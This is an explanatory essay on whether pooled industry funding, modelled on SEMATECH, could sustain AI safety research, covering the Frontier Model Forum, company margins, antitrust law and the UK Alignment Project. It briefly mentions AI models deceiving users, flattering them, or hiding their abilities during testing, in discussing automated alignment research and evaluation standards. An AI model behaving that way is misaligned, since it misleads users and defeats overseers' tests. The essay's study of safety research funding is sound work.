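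When the companies founded the Forum, the computational linguist Emily Bender described their assurances as an attempt to avoid regulation and doubted that they could regulate themselves. The Forum's design gives some support to this concern. Its members write the guidance, which has no legal force, appoint the board, and now oversee the Fund that pays for tests of their own products. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that three members have since planned a separate standards authority modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

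The Forum replies that it does not lobby, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policies. Yet in the same testimony he advised lawmakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, and he named the Forum's as an existing channel. The advice may be sound, since companies already trust these channels, but it also favors his organization.

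Another objection is that the Fund is too small and short-term to build a research field. A university cannot hire a permanent professor with a one-year grant, and a student who starts a doctorate on one will need other money to finish. The Fund's stated aim is to "support and expand" the field, and the lack of regular funding rounds may hinder that more than the size of any one grant. In its defense, short projects suit tests that would soon be out of date anyway, and the VCT shows that a modest grant can produce something many others use.

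Neither the Forum nor the Fund was set up to replace research inside AI companies. Meserole describes the Forum's mission as bringing leading developers together to advance safety and security. The Fund's launch text described a shortage of academic research, not cuts in company laboratories. The second-round calls were open to universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and businesses with a social mission. None of the Forum's three mandates requires members to keep their own safety teams, or to pay more if another member closes its team.

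## Whether pooled funding could replace safety research that AI companies cut

A shared fund for safety research would matter most if AI companies were cutting that research because their margins had shrunk. So far, no public evidence links a cut in safety research to falling margins. By late 2026 a given level of AI performance had become far cheaper, but Anthropic, whose accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares, still made an adjusted profit.

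### Falling prices and falling margins

The research group Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

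Prices can fall this fast without reducing margins. Suppose a company charges $13 for a task that costs it $7 to supply, a margin of 46%. A year later, competition forces the price down to $1. If better chips and software have cut the supply cost to 54 cents, the margin is still 46%. If the cost has fallen only to 90 cents, the margin is 10%.

Anthropic's accounts look more like the first case. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue. The report's growth rates imply that it spent about $2.1 billion a year earlier, roughly 150% of its revenue at the time. These totals don't measure margin directly, since developers also use computing power to train new models. PitchBook (2026), an investor-data firm, put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter.

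Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to expensive computing power bought at short notice. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, the margin would have been nearly three percentage points higher if usage and costs had stayed the same. The true effect was probably smaller, because lower prices attract customers and newer models may cost less to run. Still, price competition may have started to reduce Anthropic's margin.

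Companies that fall behind are more exposed to falling prices. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance drops by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals match it. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that freely available models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading companies' own models keep getting cheaper too. That may help the leaders keep their customers, but it does not guarantee them a good price.

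A sharp fall in margins would be hard for Anthropic to absorb because it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could pay for safety research through a few bad quarters if it chose to.

### Competition without a shortage of money

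AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises, though this is different from cutting research. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarizes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute gave Anthropic the highest overall safety grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

Fortune (2026) attributes changes at Anthropic and OpenAI to competition. Anthropic dropped a commitment to unilaterally hold back a new model if it did not yet know how to make the model safe. OpenAI reportedly shifted its focus away from safety research. OpenAI's shift comes closest to an actual cut, but the reported cause is competition, not thin margins.

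The companies' publications are another indication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort 378 publications by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. A short product announcement counted as much as a long study, so Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company began to write more about its products. Even if the decline is real, lack of money is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly at the time.

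A consortium is poorly suited to this kind of pressure. It can split the cost of research, but companies in a race are also short of time, computing power and experienced researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a discussion of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A manager who believes this may move a good researcher from safety to work on AI that improves AI, however cheap shared safety research becomes.

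Pressure on profit margins has not led AI companies to cut safety research so far, but this is only mildly reassuring. Electric utilities began cutting research about five years before most of their customers could choose a supplier. If AI companies also made cuts early, a pooled fund would need to be running before their accounts showed any trouble.

### What 1% of sales would raise

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders count staff instead. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety jobs to a "rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, gives the estimate as 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff worked at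 OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The total is rough because the companies may define safety work differently.

If we assume that each of these people costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total is $373 million before computing costs. The table applies SEMATECH's dues (1% of sales, capped at $15 million) to three AI developers' total annual sales, estimated as four times their latest quarter's sales.

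| Company | Annual sales at the latest quarterly rate | Dues at 1%, no cap | Dues at 1%, $15 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $678 million | $15 million |
| Google | $510 billion | $5.1 billion | $15 million |
| Microsoft | $369 billion | $3.7 billion | $15 million |

The uncapped figures for Google and Microsoft are much too high for a fair comparison. SEMATECH did not charge IBM dues on its computer sales, so an AI consortium modeled on it would not charge Google dues on advertising sales or Microsoft dues on Windows sales. Anthropic's figure does not need this correction, and its dues alone would be 226 times the $3 million that the Frontier Model Forum received in fiscal 2025.

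With the cap, the rule would raise at most $90 million from the Forum's six members, and would reach that total only if each had AI sales above $1.5 billion a year. That is 30 times the Forum's revenue, yet Anthropic would pay only about 0.02% of its sales. Prices have nearly tripled since SEMATECH's founding, so a cap of the same real value would raise roughly $260 million.

Whether such sums could replace lost research depends on how useful shared research is to each company. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each cut 62 safety researchers, half the average number at the three companies, each losing $62 million of research a year. If all three could use everything a shared fund produced, $62 million a year would replace all their losses. But Irwin and Klenow's estimate for SEMATECH implied that a dollar of shared research was worth only about 9 cents of a member's own research.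 At that rate, the fund would need almost $690 million a year. At the 25 to 33 cents that the largest SEMATECH members may have gained, it would need about $190 million to $250 million.

The capped dues of $90 million would therefore be enough only if each shared dollar replaced at least 69 cents of a company's own research. Tests for dangerous knowledge of viruses might reach that level, since every company needs nearly the same tests, but research on how one company's model behaves during training probably would not. The Forum's current revenue would replace less than 5% of the loss even if all of it paid for research that every company could use.

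Dues tied to sales would also change quickly. A year earlier, 1% of Anthropic's revenue would have been only about $55 million a year. A consortium that hired many researchers during such a boom might have to dismiss them if sales fell, so it would need reserves or multi-year commitments to support long-term work.

### Models, computing power and staff

Pooled funding alone would not give outside researchers access to a company's newest models. A safety researcher inside the company can work on a model before its release, inspect its internal workings and retrain it. An outsider with an ordinary paid account can mostly just send a model questions and read the answers.

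Outsiders can do more with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the best open-weight model performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Companies' unreleased models are further ahead, so outsiders may still be the last to study problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

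AI companies can sometimes trade access to their models, though each test depends on the consent of the company that owns the model. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tested each other's models for safety before release. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, were reluctant even to share the steps they used to make a chip.

Computing power is easier to buy, but it is expensive. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A fund could therefore rent capacity elsewhere, but it would rent in the same market that reduced Anthropic's margin, where buyers without long contracts pay much more.

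Pooled safety funding is far smaller than a leading company's spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, or about $108 million a day, in the third quarter of 2026. The capped dues from all six Forum members would cover less than one day of that spending, and the $12 million AI Safety Fund would cover less than three hours. Much safety research needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power, but a fund could not repeat a leading company's training run to find out what caused an unwanted behavior.

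People are even scarcer. SEMATECH borrowed about 220 technical staff from its members. If an AI consortium borrowed that many safety researchers, it would take well over half of the 373 that Olson counted at four companies. That would move safety research out of the companies instead of adding to it, and leave them with fewer people able to apply the results.

AI agents may ease that shortage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

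This is the strongest evidence that useful safety research does not always need a secret model or a large staff. Outsiders can obtain open models like those in the study, and the falling price of AI makes this way of working cheaper every year, both for a small fund and for the companies. But the study covered failures that researchers already knew how to measure, while much of basic research involves finding out what to measure. A company would also need its own safety team to check that a method developed on a small model works on its largest one.

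### Do safety results spill over more?

AI developers compete fiercely for customers, which in Katz's model counts against joint research. But an accident at one company could hurt them all, which may still make sharing safety methods worthwhile.

Suppose a company could spend $30 million on a method that lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point at any developer that uses it. An accident would cost the developer responsible $2 billion. It would also cost each of five rivals $500 million, because frightened customers and new laws would affect them all. If the company keeps the method secret, it is worth $20 million to the company, which is less than it costs. If the company gives the method away, each rival's lower risk is worth another $5 million to the company, so the total rises to $45 million and the research is worth paying for.

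In the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model, a firm gains from its rival's research only when more than half of the benefit spills over. In the safety example, a company gains a little even from methods that its rivals keep secret, because those rivals are less likely to have an accident. Free riding is still a problem, because if one company funded the research alone, the other five would each gain $45 million without paying anything. If all six agreed to pay $5 million, none would have a reason to wait for another to go first.

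Whether AI developers have a reason to share their safety methods depends on whom the public blames for an accident. If people distrust only the company responsible, its customers may move to its competitors. Developers who could profit from a competitor's mistake would have a reason to keep their safety methods to themselves. A failure that seems to come from the technology itself is more likely to hurt every developer.

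Some safety research also improves the product. Researchers worked on training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, and the technique became a main way to turn raw language models into useful chatbots. A company that shared such a discovery before its rivals had it would have given up a large advantage. Companies may also restrict safety publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though it bases this only on conversations with people its author knows.

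The companies that most need the results may also be the least able to use them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the Forum. They could read published research without paying for it, and other developers would have reason to want them to, since the risk is shared. But a safety team of two or three people, the size Olson's count gives for xAI, would struggle to adapt many methods to its models, and free results do little to reduce the risk from a company that lacks this absorptive capacity.

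Safety research therefore seems a better subject for pooling than chip processes were, especially when it concerns accidents that would damage the whole industry.

### What antitrust law protects

American law already allows competitors to do safety research together. In 1993 Congress extended the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 to some joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Consortium members that want the act's protection from triple antitrust damages must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement.

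This protection does not extend to agreements to slow development. The act excludes agreements that restrict what other research a member may do, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's own results or confidential information. A joint program to study deceptive AI could qualify, but a promise by the same companies to train no larger models for six months would not, because it would restrict their research outside the program. Such a promise might still be legal, but the companies would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and could owe triple damages if they lost.

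The exclusion also covers agreements that *require* members to do other research. Members of a safety consortium need their own safety teams to use its findings. A consortium rule that every member must keep such a team would stop companies from treating their dues as a replacement for in-house work, but it would probably fall outside the act's protection. A government could avoid this problem by imposing the rule by law.

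The difference between joint research and a joint slowdown became a practical issue in September 2026, when the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

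Altman's view is easier to defend for research than for a slowdown. A single company may also choose to slow down, and Stan reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would do so. Anthropic's position is harder to carry out alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to say that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will limit the pace of development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The research law does not protect that kind of cooperation.

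For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about a new exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be all that companies need for pooled research. Regulators could confirm, for example, that companies may exchange test results on dangerous abilities but not prices or release dates. Clear rules might have shortened the Forum's long negotiations over what its members could share.

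### A standards body without a research budget

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a self-regulator, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan, citing a report in The Information, writes that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

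The reported plan includes no money for research, but standards could increase demand for it. If every developer had to test whether a model can hide its abilities, sharing the cost of one reliable test would be cheaper than each building its own. Such standards would mostly encourage evaluations, which the AI Safety Fund already supports, and would do less for research without an immediate use.

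The planned AI authority also differs from its model, FINRA, because without government backing it would have to persuade companies to join. Federal law requires almost all American brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot avoid its fees by leaving. If Congress made membership in the AI authority compulsory, the authority could collect a research levy much like the one Romer proposed. It would then face the danger Romer saw in levies, since three of the largest developers would have designed the rules that their smaller competitors had to follow.

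Joint standards may also carry more legal risk for companies than joint research. A 2004 amendment to the research act gave similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

### Public and company money in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a British program, is closer to a pooled fund for basic safety research. It grew from just over £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million (about $36 million) in February 2026, which is three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers. Four are AI or cloud companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The others include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, along with charities and investors. Google and Meta, which belong to the Forum, are not on the list.

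OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total. It joined only after others had committed £15 million, so the public and charitable money did not depend on its contribution. The project is therefore less vulnerable than a consortium funded only by its members, because most of the money would remain if one company left.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute chose 101 for full proposals and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the programme could also offer computing power and credits for using companies' models. Some of the researchers it turned down could presumably have put money from a larger pool to use.

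The research is also more basic than most of what the AI Safety Fund supports. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behavior. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. These projects can go ahead even if no company needs the results for its next release.

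The arrangement suggests that companies will help pay for long-term safety research when someone else chooses the projects. SEMATECH also had generous public funding, but its members selected the projects. In this arrangement, a government institute runs the selection with expert reviewers and a moderation board. The companies give up control and in return share the cost with governments and charities.

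The project's future is less certain. When the UK government announced the first grants in February 2026, it said a second round was due to open, and the institute expected applications that summer. The institute now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This does not show that donors withdrew, but researchers who won a grant in the first round cannot count on a second, which makes long-term work difficult to plan.

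Companies have since promised much more for a different joint effort with the British government. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. That is more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project, so AI companies can afford larger safety funds than those that exist now. The "resources" may include computing power or access to the companies' models as well as cash, which would give the laboratory some of what money alone cannot buy. But the promise is for biosecurity, which a company can support without funding any research into how its own models work.
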